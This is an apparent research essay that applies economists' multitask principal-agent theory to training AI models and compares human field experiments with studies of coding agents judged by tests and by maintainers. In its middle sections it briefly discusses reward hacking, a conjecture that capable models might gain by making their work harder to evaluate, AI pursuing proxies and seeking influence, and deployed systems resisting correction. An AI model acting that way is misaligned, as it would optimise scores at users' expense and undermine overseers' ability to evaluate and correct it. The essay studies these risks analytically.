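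Nobody appears to have shown that the index predicts anything in practice. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for examining reward models that includes a version of the index, based on how well a set of test questions covers each quality. He proposes leaving one quality out of the evaluation, computing the index, training a model against the reward and checking whether that quality is the one that gets worse, but he has not yet run this experiment. He also found that the parts of a reward model that seem to contribute most to its score are often not the parts whose alteration changes the score most. He used only one pair of answers for each quality tested, and the calculation differs from Wang and Huang's, but the result suggests that looking inside a reward model doesn't make its workings obvious.

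### Whether losses grow as coverage falls

A second proposition concerns models that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Wang and Huang assume in their fifth axiom that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that many pairs of tools add another, because the model must also combine them correctly. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer with a budget for five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions in the first case, but at most a tenth of the dimensions in the second. Coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

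This much follows from the axiom. Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion must also grow, citing Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion increases as coverage falls. But Proposition 1 compares the agent's behaviour with the first best and does not show how distortion changes with coverage.

The claim is easy to test in the square-root example with many equally valuable dimensions and λ = 0.5. In the middle column below, each scored dimension has a reward weight of 1. In the last column, the total reward weight is constant, so each scored dimension gets more weight when fewer are scored.

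| Dimensions scored | Share of first-best value kept, weight of 1 each | Share kept, constant total weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 0.943 | 0.816 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.197 |

With a weight of 1 each, the loss is greatest when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. It nearly disappears when the evaluation covers almost none of them, because nearly every dimension then has the same effective weight and the agent divides its effort almost correctly. The agent in this model always spends its whole budget and already shares the developer's values to some degree, so scores can only misdirect its effort. An agent that nobody scored would behave perfectly, like the home remodelling contractor on a fixed wage.

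The rest of the preprint doesn't fix the argument, because it discusses nonlinear values, how many dimensions to count, and correlations between dimensions, but not how the reward weights change with coverage. The preprint also makes a related claim that better coverage and better absorption of the developer's values reinforce each other. It supports this with an intuition rather than a proof, and in this example the opposite is true at low coverage.

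The last column shows that an additional assumption could make the main claim hold. That assumption may also be the more realistic one for some systems, since training methods that rescale rewards within each group of attempts can push as hard on one criterion as on ten. Whether tool use makes distortion worse would then depend on how developers combine their scores. A good test would be to give the same model more tools and measure the qualities that nobody scores, as Wang and Huang suggest.

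They also consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single number carries only one dimension of information, so it leaves nearly all of the quality space uncontrolled. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly attributes reward hacking partly to compressing complex human goals into simple scores. But a single number can be enough if it combines the qualities with the right weights. For example, if the developer values code quality and documentation quality equally, maximising their sum produces the right mixture. In the economists' terms, congruity depends more on whether the score points in the right direction than on how many scores there are. Getting such a number from a rater or an AI judge is difficult in practice, because they may overlook the documentation or give it the wrong weight.

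### What counts as effort

The human programmer decides how to spend her day. A model has no working day, and several different things could take its place.

The closest counterpart is the amount of text and computation the model uses on a job. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats this as the agent's budget. In the paper's setup, the designer can reward only broad features of an answer, each of which depends on several finer characteristics. A larger budget yields more output but doesn't expand the range of mixtures of characteristics the designer can get from a single model.

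This interpretation works when the budget is tight. A length penalty like Cursor's makes documentation compete with everything else the model writes. But if a coding model usually stops well short of its limit, it could add documentation without taking anything away from the code. Documentation may still be thin because nothing rewards it, but weakening the reward for passing tests wouldn't help.

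Effort could also mean the network's capacity. A model has a fixed number of weights, and training that improves one skill can disturb others that depend on the same weights. How scarce this capacity is presumably depends on the model's size and the amount of training.

A third possibility is that the effort being divided is training itself, since computing time spent on coding problems could have gone to something else. The developer, rather than the AI model, decides how to divide it. If documentation is poor because few of the training problems asked for it, the developer should change the selection of problems. The principal-agent model adds little here, except in describing how the developer's own managers may be rewarding the team for its benchmark score.

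### What replaces wages and risk aversion

The programmer's employer has to compensate her for effort and risk. A developer currently does not have to compensate a model for either, and giving a reward of 1 costs no more than giving a reward of 0. Two arguments for weak incentives therefore apply much less to models.

The first is the agent's dislike of risk. Noise in the tests makes a model's training slower and less reliable, but the developer can often make up for it with more attempts. The second is the agent's discomfort, which was the only reason not to pay the programmer the full value of code in the earlier numerical example. A developer doesn't have to pay for a model's discomfort, although computing time still costs money. The argument about lost value still applies. If working code is useless without documentation, strong rewards for code alone are harmful however little the model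 costs.

Discretionary judgement is also easier to use in training a model because it doesn't depend on the developer's reputation for honesty. A firm can save money by withholding a subjective bonus, but a developer gains nothing by withholding a reward a model has earned, and the training process applies whatever score it receives. The scores still require an accurate judge, and a developer who promises discretionary bonuses to human raters still needs a reputation for honesty.

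Entropy terms and penalties can limit how strongly a model responds to rewards. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the agent is a language model whose best response includes an entropy term, which discourages it from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. A related method, common in RLHF, penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under the standard form of this penalty, the ideal response is found by multiplying each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with that answer's reward, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

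Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are originally documented and pass the tests, 30% are documented and fail, 30% are undocumented and pass, and 20% are undocumented and fail. If the reward multiplies the odds of a passing program relative to a failing one by nine, the pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, while the share with documentation falls only from 50% to 42%. Even an unlimited reward would lower that share no further than 40%, the documented share of the programs that originally passed. Nothing in this calculation drives the unscored quality to zero, although a length penalty could lower it further and real training may not reach the ideal response.

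### Substitutes and complements

If the figures in that example are swapped, so that 30% of programs are documented and pass while 20% are undocumented and pass, the share of documented programs rises from 50% to 58%, even though the reward doesn't depend on documentation. The correlation between documentation and passing in the model's existing output plays a role similar to the interaction between tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's formula.

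The same two qualities could be substitutes within a single answer and complements over a whole training run. In an answer of limited length, a paragraph of documentation displaces other content, but learning to plan a program carefully during training might improve both the code and its explanation. Wang and Huang allow for this and say that unscored qualities may "free-ride" on scored ones, but they maintain that some under-investment will remain unless the correlation is perfect. They measure under-investment against the first best. A model can fall short of that standard on documentation and still write better documentation than it did before training, so the proposition does not imply that unscored qualities will get worse.

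Direct evidence would require training a model on one task and measuring its performance on others. Nadaf provides less direct evidence by comparing how two open reward models internally represent helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Each quality corresponds to a direction inside the model, and the measure he used is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in one model and from 0.34 to 0.95 in the other, so none of the qualities appeared to conflict. However, this comparison only covers how the reward models represent quality, and it provides little evidence about whether a model producing the answers has to give up one quality to get more of another.

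Training could also spread bad habits, including learned cheating, from one task to another. The sign of the interaction between tasks therefore has to be determined empirically, and it may differ between a short coding exercise and a long project. Without knowing it, a developer can't use the economic model to decide whether to strengthen or weaken the reward for the measured task.

### Reservations about principal-agent models

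A wider debate about applying this literature to AI began with a disagreement over catastrophic risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies and some come to seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous *agency rents*, the gains an agent receives beyond the minimum needed to get the work done. He argued that anyone who expected AI to differ radically from the cases economists had studied should explain why.

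Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that the literature neither supports nor refutes Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, since AI systems could accumulate influence from ordinary ones. They also call the models "brittle", because the results depend heavily on specific assumptions. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas in many stories about AI accidents, the problem is that the designer didn't foresee what the system would do. A modeler could assume this ignorance, but the bad outcome would then follow almost immediately, so we would learn little from the model.

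Hanson replied that they had overstated his position, since he had made a claim about who bears the burden of argument. Another reply was that the complaint about sensitive assumptions could be made about any theory in any field. A further comment defended simple models with the example of supply and demand, which is useful even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Wei Dai, who often writes on AI alignment, challenged the claim that AI agents "will" get some rents. He cited a standard model with imperfect monitoring in which the agent earns no rent because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson then changed "will" to "could".

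Multitask distortion doesn't depend on who is right about rents. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the salary can be low enough to leave the programmer no better off than in another job, and she will still neglect documentation if the firm pays only for code. The objection that the model is brittle is more serious. In the earlier examples, the best bonus for code ranged from 1.5 to zero depending on how the two tasks interacted and what documentation was worth. If such small changes matter for a human employee, a developer shouldn't expect to get the right reward strength for an AI system from the formula.

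Another objection is that most economic models assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, doubts that institutions could reliably detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post answered that the "contract" with an AI system is better understood as its motivational system, which needs no court to enforce it. Carlier and Davidson agreed that enforcement wasn't a decisive objection. The commenter seems to be right about the training stage, because the algorithm applies the reward automatically. Armstrong's worry applies more to a deployed system, which may be able to resist correction.

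Carlier and Davidson think the most serious difficulty is that economists rarely study agents who are more capable than their principals. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Their post doesn't describe the search in detail, so there may be others. This gap in the research matters for ordinary training too, since a rater may be unable to follow the program she is judging. Wang and Huang suggest that as models become more capable, their work may become harder to evaluate even if they don't try to deceive anyone. They conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a model would benefit from spending part of its effort on making evaluation harder, but they have only a partial argument for this.

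## Factory workers, teachers and bank staff in field experiments

Testing whether a bonus for one task draws effort away from others requires measuring work that the employer doesn't measure. Economists have done this in real workplaces. Three field experiments, in Chinese factories, Pakistani schools and a bank, are directly relevant to the choice between a fixed metric and a manager's judgement.

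### A quantity bonus in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) studied 126 regular workers at five factories in Fujian province, who packed clocks, alarms and GPS accessories or did simple assembly. The factories counted each worker's output but checked quality only by sampling, never more than 5% of the goods. They kept no record of who had made the sampled items, so a careless worker ran almost no risk. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and recorded each worker's mistakes every hour.

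Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline round of a few hours, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups swapped for the final round. The target averaged 24% above baseline output, and in one session the bonus came to about 40% of a normal day's pay. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

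Some of the factories normally paid workers a flat hourly wage, and others paid a piece rate. The table gives the raw averages for each. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number they could have made.

| Usual pay | Round | Units per hour | Defect rate | Hours in which the worker reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Baseline | 68 | 1.9% | 8% |
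| Flat wage | Thank-you letter | 89 | 2.4% | 51% |
| Flat wage | Bonus | 117 | 3.2% | 87% |
| Piece rate | Baseline | 568 | 0.1% | 15% |
| Piece rate | Thank-you letter | 576 | 0.1% | 23% |
| Piece rate | Bonus | 595 | 0.1% | 31% |

The fairest comparison is between the letter and the bonus, because the same people worked under both for about the same number of hours. Among flat-wage workers, the bonus raised output by 31%, and the defect rate rose from 2.4% to 3.2%. Output and the defect rate changed little among piece-rate workers.

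Hong and colleagues' regressions, which compare each worker with herself, give a similar gain in output for the flat-wage group but a far larger loss of quality. The researchers report that the defect rate rose 97% over the letter round, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an increase of about 164%. Both figures probably exaggerate the damage. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one ten-millionth to every rate. Going from no defects to a 1% defect rate therefore counts as a hundred-thousandfold increase. They say that the result doesn't depend on the size of the added number and that the plain defect rate leads to the same conclusion. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but the raw averages are a better guide to its size.

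The bonus may still have been worthwhile despite the loss of quality. If each unit could have at most one defect, the averages would imply about 28 extra units an hour and fewer than two extra faulty ones. In the 2015 revision of their paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues note that output net of defects rose under every estimation method they tried. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory would have to lose a great deal of money on each faulty alarm to outweigh the gain from extra output.

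Hong and colleagues explain why quality fell only in the flat-wage factories by adding one assumption to the standard model, that each further unit is more tiring than the last by a growing amount. A worker on piece rates already earns something from every unit, so she has sped up to the point where going faster is hard. The same bonus therefore gets fewer extra units out of her and takes less effort away from quality. Output rose by only about 4% over the letter round, which fits this explanation. With so little effort shifted, a loss of quality would have been hard to detect.

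By the same reasoning, though, piece-rate workers should have been neglecting quality all along, yet their defect rate was the lower of the two. This comparison means little because the tasks were so different, with one group handling nearly 600 items an hour and the other about 100. The factories had chosen the form of pay to suit their main products, so the researchers could not assign it at random, and some feature of the tasks may explain the whole pattern. Managers told the researchers that the two groups of workers were not fundamentally different, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a test.

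The difference between the two groups could also easily be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale, the bonus raised defects relative to baseline by 0.97 in the flat-wage group (standard error 0.36) and by 0.31 in the piece-rate group (standard error 0.45). The difference is 0.66, with a standard error of roughly 0.58. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that flat-wage workers cut corners, but much weaker evidence that piece-rate workers behaved differently.

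The paper's later wording reflects this. The 2013 abstract describes a small increase in quantity for piece-rate workers "without affecting quality". The abstract of the article published under the same title in the *International Economic Review* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) drops this description and reports that the effect is statistically significant only for flat-rate workers. The headline numbers had changed earlier, although the underlying estimates were the same. The 2013 version compared the bonus with the baseline round and reported 25.6% more output and 61.3% more defects, while the 2015 version compared it with the letter round and reported 16.2% and 72.4%.

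The thank-you letter raised output in the flat-wage group by about 23% over baseline. The regressions show no increase in defects, although they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The workers could apparently speed up quite a lot without becoming careless. Unlike the letter, the money made speed worth more to them than care.

Many earlier studies found little or no trade-off between quantity and quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because the employees in those studies knew that somebody could see the unrewarded part of their work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories used tasks whose quality managers could observe, and it found no loss of quality from a quantity bonus. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, in which an economics journal paid its referees for reporting on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who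 knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. An employer who can't pay for quality may therefore still protect it by checking it and telling employees that it is checked.

### Test scores and principals' ratings in Pakistani schools

The factory experiment had no discretionary bonus to compare with the metric. Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, made that comparison in 234 schools belonging to a large private school system in Pakistan. They assigned each school at random to one of three ways of setting its teachers' raises at the end of 2018:

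- Every teacher got 5%.
- The teacher's manager, usually the principal or vice-principal, rated her, and the rating determined her raise.
- Her students' test results determined her raise. The measure compared each student with others across the school system who had started at the same level.

The second and third schemes used the same scale: teachers competed within their own school, with the top tenth getting 10%, the bottom 2% getting nothing, and the rest getting amounts in between. Managers could reward whatever they liked, but they had to give each teacher four to ten criteria at the start of the year. These might include better spoken English among her students, calmer classes or help with an after-school event.

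The researchers tested the students in January 2019, surveyed them about their attitudes and analysed 6,800 hours of classroom video. The table shows the effects compared with the flat raise. Student outcomes are in standard deviations (sd), so an effect of 0.09 would move a median student to about the 54th percentile. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap this large between the two schemes if they had the same effect.

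| Outcome | Raises set by test scores | Raises set by managers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (sd) | +0.092 | +0.086 | 0.89 |
| Student attitudes overall (sd) | −0.033 | +0.017 | 0.09 |
| Love of learning (sd) | −0.088 | 0.000 | 0.08 |
| Wish to change school (sd) | +0.086 | −0.032 | under 0.01 |
| Teaching quality (7-point scale) | −0.071 | −0.002 | 0.10 |
| Test preparation (minutes in every 20) | +0.58 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
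| Days the teacher was present | +2.4 | +5.9 | 0.30 |

Both schemes raised test scores by almost the same amount, although the managers' scheme did not tie raises to the tests. The January test also counted towards raises in the test-score schools, so drilling could have inflated the results there. But scores also rose on questions from earlier grades and from international tests, which teachers had little reason to drill.

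In the test-score schools, teachers lectured more, and their classrooms became harsher, with more shouting and punishment. Test preparation went up fivefold, though only to about 43 seconds in every 20 minutes. But teachers under both schemes got somewhat better at adapting lessons to students of different levels.

The evidence of harm to students is thinner than Brown and Andrabi's summary suggests. Compared with the flat raise, neither the decrease in love of learning, which they call significant, nor the decline in overall attitudes is clearly distinguishable from zero. The firmest result, on students' wish to change school, rests on a single survey question. Only about 33 schools had the test-score scheme, and the attitude results, unlike the test results, don't adjust for where students started. There is fairly good evidence that students fared better under managers' ratings than under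 test-based pay, but it is less certain whether test-based pay left them worse off than a flat raise.

By contrast, Hong and colleagues cite experiments with performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India that found gains on the rewarded measures and no harm on the unrewarded ones. Those experiments may have measured different things, since a test in an unrewarded subject would not show whether a student has come to dislike school.

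The managers succeeded partly because they already cared about test scores. When Brown and Andrabi asked them to rate imaginary teachers, they gave twice as much weight to students' test progress as to attendance or to keeping order. Real teachers with better test progress and attendance also got higher ratings. The managers were worse at judging teaching methods, and gave lower ratings to teachers who let students talk more.

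These managers also knew their staff unusually well. They observed each teacher 4.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 times in a sample of American schools, and spent about a third of their time managing staff. The scheme had no effect on test scores in the fifth of cases where colleagues thought the manager's ratings were least accurate.

### Noise and distortion in teachers' pay

Brown and Andrabi also tried to separate two possible faults of test-based pay, distortion and noise.

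In a contest for raises, noise weakens the incentive even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The raises always range from nothing to 10%, so effort has less effect on a person's raise when luck plays a larger part in the ranking. In Brown and Andrabi's simplified model, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of the share of pay differences that effort explains. If luck accounts for half the differences, the incentive is 71% as strong as it would be without luck. Student learning then depends on this strength multiplied by the scheme's congruity.

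To measure noise, the researchers asked teachers whether their raise was out of their control, whether harder work earned more and whether the scheme motivated them. Teachers thought managers' ratings were the less noisy basis for pay, by 0.14 sd. To estimate how noise affects learning, the researchers compared accurate managers with inaccurate ones. A manager's accuracy should affect the noise in teachers' pay only where her rating sets the raise, so any extra difference in test scores between accurate and inaccurate managers in those schools, compared with other schools, should come from noise. On this basis, an extra 1 sd of noise lowers test scores by about 0.17 sd.

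The method is reasonable but fragile. Managers' accuracy only weakly predicted perceived noise. In the teacher-level data, pay also seemed noisier under inaccurate managers in schools where the ratings did not affect pay, so schools with inaccurate managers probably differ in other ways. The same method implies that one standard deviation of noise cuts a teacher's working week of about 40 hours by 13 hours. That is hard to believe, especially as clock-in records show no clear effect of either scheme on the length of the working day.

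To study distortion, the researchers used the goals that managers had set for their teachers before anyone knew which scheme the school would get. Some managers emphasised administrative work, others teaching methods, training or test targets. The researchers then checked whether those goals had more effect in schools where the manager would later set the raises. Training goals and test targets both raised test scores. Test targets also lowered students' scores on the attitude survey by 0.16 sd, though this estimate is only borderline significant. A manager with complete discretion can apparently cause the same problems as test-based pay by caring mostly about tests.

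Brown and Andrabi estimated that, compared with the test-score scheme, the lower noise of managers' ratings should raise test scores by about 0.024 sd, and their lighter emphasis on tests should lower them by about 0.03. The sum is almost exactly the observed gap of −0.006. The match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in the noise estimate alone is many times larger than the small remainder. For student attitudes, the two channels explain less than half of the 0.043 sd gap.

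One reason may be that in the model, as in Budde's version, there is no unrewarded effort to lose, so paying for test scores can't draw effort away from anything. It can still harm students if it rewards damaging methods, such as shouting. If attitudes did decline in the test-score schools, either harmful methods or diverted effort could be the cause, and a principal would want to know which. Limiting harsh discipline would help if the methods were to blame, but it wouldn't restore any time teachers had taken from more enjoyable lessons.

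### Better figures for bank managers

Manthei and Sliwka (2019), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, studied a retail bank where managers already set bonuses by judgement. In the experiment, some managers got objective figures on their employees' performance but still decided the bonuses themselves. Effort and profit rose, mainly in larger branches and on products with lower profit margins. Hong and colleagues cite the bank as a case where objective measures raised profits even though the job had several parts.

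More measurement made the bank employees' effort less lopsided, which seems to conflict with the factory result. The explanation is that a manager without figures has to find out for herself what each employee is doing, and her time is limited. She sensibly looks first at whatever makes the bank the most money, so employees get little credit for selling low-margin products. In a large branch, she also can't keep up with everyone. Her limited time therefore distorts her judgement even if her priorities are perfect.

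Suppose effort on loans is worth 1 per unit to the bank and effort on savings plans is worth 0.4, with the same simple cost of effort as in Budde's version of the model. A manager who sees all effort would reward each task at its full value and achieve the first-best surplus of 0.58. In a small branch without figures, she notices 80% of the effort on loans and 20% of the effort on savings plans, so the effective rewards are 0.8 and 0.08, and the surplus is 0.51. In a branch twice the size, she notices half as much of each, and the surplus falls to 0.34. Complete figures would add 0.07 to the surplus in the small branch and 0.24 in the large one. In the small branch, they would increase effort on loans by a quarter and effort on savings plans fivefold. These numbers are invented, but the results match both patterns that Manthei and Sliwka found.

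The factories also had figures for each worker, but only for quantity. A factory manager who set bonuses by judgement with only those figures to go on might well have rewarded speed and got the same careless work. Figures help when they cover the parts of the job that the manager was overlooking. Profit is an incomplete measure too, because selling a customer an unsuitable product raises profit at first, while the loss may appear years later or fall entirely on the customer.

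### Favouritism, leniency and lobbying

The usual complaint about discretion is that managers abuse it. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, analyse supervisors who prefer some subordinates to others and enjoy the power to reward them. Favouritism costs the firm money because it makes rewards arbitrary and puts the wrong people in the better jobs. The firm can limit the damage with bureaucratic rules, but supervisors want authority, so it has to weigh limiting favouritism against giving them that authority.

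A manager who hates unpleasant conversations may also be too lenient and rate nearly everyone as good. Extra effort then earns almost nothing, and the bonus amounts to a flat wage. Discretion over ratings also gives employees a reason to lobby the boss, which takes time away from work and may raise their bonus more than working would.

Most of the evidence here comes from the Pakistani schools, and it appears encouraging. Brown and Andrabi asked teachers whether their scheme unfairly favoured certain people, and whether colleagues did favours, negotiated or paid bribes to get a higher raise. Teachers under managers' ratings were no more likely to report these things than teachers under test-based pay. They thought administrative tasks counted for slightly more, however, which may reflect a mild form of pleasing the boss.

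In a companion study that Brown and Andrabi summarise, men received ratings 10% higher than women with similar teaching behaviour and student results, but only when the rating affected pay. The gap disappeared when managers gave ratings purely as feedback, and it shrank considerably when they monitored teachers more often. The managers did not seem to think that men were better teachers, so the bias probably has more to do with how hard it is to refuse a man a raise. In the introduction to *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, a version of the main paper published a month later, Andrabi and Brown (2022) say they found no evidence of gender bias. That fits what teachers reported, but not the gap in the ratings. Staff may not notice a bias of this size, in which case surveys about fairness are a weak test for it.

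We can learn almost nothing about leniency from the experiment, because its rules made leniency harmless. A manager could call all her teachers excellent, but raises depended on their ranking, and only a tenth of them could get the top raise. The results may not hold in a firm that lets managers give any number of high ratings. The fixed distribution also has a drawback, because teachers in the same school compete for the same raises and could lose money by helping a colleague.

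The factory bonus involved no discretion, so it provides no evidence on these faults. In the bank, figures may have made an unfair bonus harder to justify as well as helping managers see more, and we can't tell from higher profits alone which effect mattered.

### When judgement beats a metric

Brown and Andrabi's formula gives a rough way to compare test-based pay with principals' ratings when the spread of raises is the same. Suppose a test has a congruity of 0.8 and effort explains half of the differences in test-based pay. The test scores 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. A principal has better priorities, with a congruity of 0.95, but she rarely visits classrooms, so effort explains only 30% of the differences in her ratings. She scores 0.52, slightly below the test. If she visits often enough to raise that share to half, she scores 0.67, well above the test.

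Managers therefore need to judge work accurately as well as have good priorities. The managers in Pakistan had fairly good priorities and spent a lot of time watching people work, but the least accurate of them achieved nothing. A firm that replaces a metric with managers' judgement but doesn't give them time to look at the work may end up with weaker incentives and possibly more bias.

The formula leaves out goodwill, which the factory experiment suggests is important. Flat-wage workers took some care over quality without any reward for it, and the bonus reduced that care. Judgement has its biggest advantage over a narrow metric in jobs like this, where people willingly do valuable work that isn't measured and nobody can see when they stop. A metric is safer when the neglected part of the job is minor or when neglect soon becomes visible. A flat wage also protects goodwill, but it was hard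 to justify in Pakistan, where managers' ratings raised test scores with no detectable harm to students' attitudes.

A firm can use both measurement and judgment. Bank managers made better use of their discretion once they had figures, and closer monitoring reduced the bias against women in Pakistan. Both results suggest giving the measurements to the person who judges and letting her decide how much they should count. This arrangement still depends on her honesty, which none of the experiments tested very hard. The factory bonus lasted a day and the teachers' contracts a year. Employees who expect the same manager to set their pay for a decade have far more reason to win her favor, and more time to learn what she likes.

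## Coding agents scored by tests and by maintainers

In the factory experiment, inspectors secretly looked for faults that the employer never counted. Researchers have run a similar check on coding agents, which are language models that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. The researchers take agent-written code that has already passed automatic tests and ask experienced programmers whether they would accept it.

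### Hidden tests and code review

SWE-bench Verified, the most cited benchmark of this kind, consists of 500 Python tasks from open-source projects. Each task is based on a reported problem, or *issue*, that a human developer fixed. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and submits a *patch*, which is a set of changes to the files. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests. The first group, which the agent can't see, fails on the old code and should pass once a patch solves the problem. The second group already passed on the old code and should still pass. A patch that passes every test counts as a success. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports that the benchmark also resets the test files before grading, so any tests the agent wrote don't affect its score.

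In an ordinary project, the patch would arrive as a *pull request*, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, would read it before merging it into the main code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists what maintainers look for. The patch should solve the problem without breaking anything else. It should also pass the project's build and style checks, change only what it needs to, follow the project's conventions and come with tests that would have failed before the fix. The benchmark's tests cover only the first requirement, and only for the cases their author thought of.

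One of Lu and colleagues' tasks shows why better tests wouldn't close the whole gap. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The fault matters only to people who work on the code later, and a maintainer can see it by reading the code.

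### METR's first comparison

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. These had taken the human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed all the tests from the human fix in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was fit to merge as submitted. The table shows how common each type of fault was.

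| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core function | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 attempts was good enough to merge, but 11 of them had also failed the tests, so the comparison between tests and reviewers depends on the other four. If half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no good ones about one time in 16.

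The four patches were also fairly close to acceptable. The reviewers estimated that a person could repair one in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job. One patch added a function that splits text without breaking up an emoji. It passed all 26 test cases, but it repeated work an existing function already did, included redundant checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer thought it needed 15 minutes of work. METR adds that these two projects have stricter standards than much other software.

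### Blind review by maintainers

A larger study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, fixed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The study was lenient towards the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

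The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because the human patches all pass the tests. Much of the disagreement over the human patches seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated around 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

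Averaged over the five models, the gap between test scores and acceptance was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, counting every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection. The adjustment divides the 23% by 0.68, which gives roughly 33%, about 24 points below the test score.

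The adjustment assumes that the maintainers rejected good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accepted a bad patch. If they accepted some bad ones, the true gap is larger than the adjusted one. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects. That would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. A rough calculation puts the true acceptance rate for such patches between 55% and 81%, which would make the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. The gap is substantial even at the low end of that range.

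The maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because the patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so style and documentation don't explain the whole gap. In those cases the tests didn't check thoroughly enough whether the code worked, so the agent hadn't necessarily neglected one goal for another.

METR also estimated that test scores were rising faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year. We might expect the gap to widen if training on tests were drawing more and more effort away from quality. But the evidence that it is widening is weak. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the trend lines are fitted to only five models. Without GPT-5, the only one that was not state of the art when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.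 METR calls the trend only suggestive.

### Neglect, difficulty or a missing request

Neither study shows why quality lagged behind test scores. One possible explanation is multitask distortion from training on tests. METR hints at this in its first study, where it expects models trained on verifiable rewards to do better at work that a program can check. Quality may also be harder to achieve, because it depends on conventions that a newcomer has to infer from a large project, or the agents may not have been asked for it. All three explanations would lead to patches that pass the tests and fail the review.

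METR's data can show that a test score overstates how much of an agent's work is ready to use, but they can't show that training on tests caused the shortfall. Showing that would require measuring the same model before and after such training, or training two copies with different rewards. METR had only finished commercial models to work with, and it did not know exactly what their developers had rewarded.

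The lack of a request can't explain every fault in the first study. METR's prompt told the agent to run any style checks the project had, yet three of the four passing patches had formatting, style-check or typing problems. Documentation was also inadequate in three of the four, but the prompt didn't mention it beyond asking for instructions on testing the change. The attempts that failed the tests were no better documented, so the table gives no sign that passing the tests took effort away from documentation. With only four passing attempts, though, a trade-off would have been easy to miss.

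Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, tested how much it helps to ask models to preserve existing code. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and had models fix them. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines of checks and conversions. The researchers scored each working repair by how much more of the program it changed than necessary, with zero for a minimal repair. When they asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

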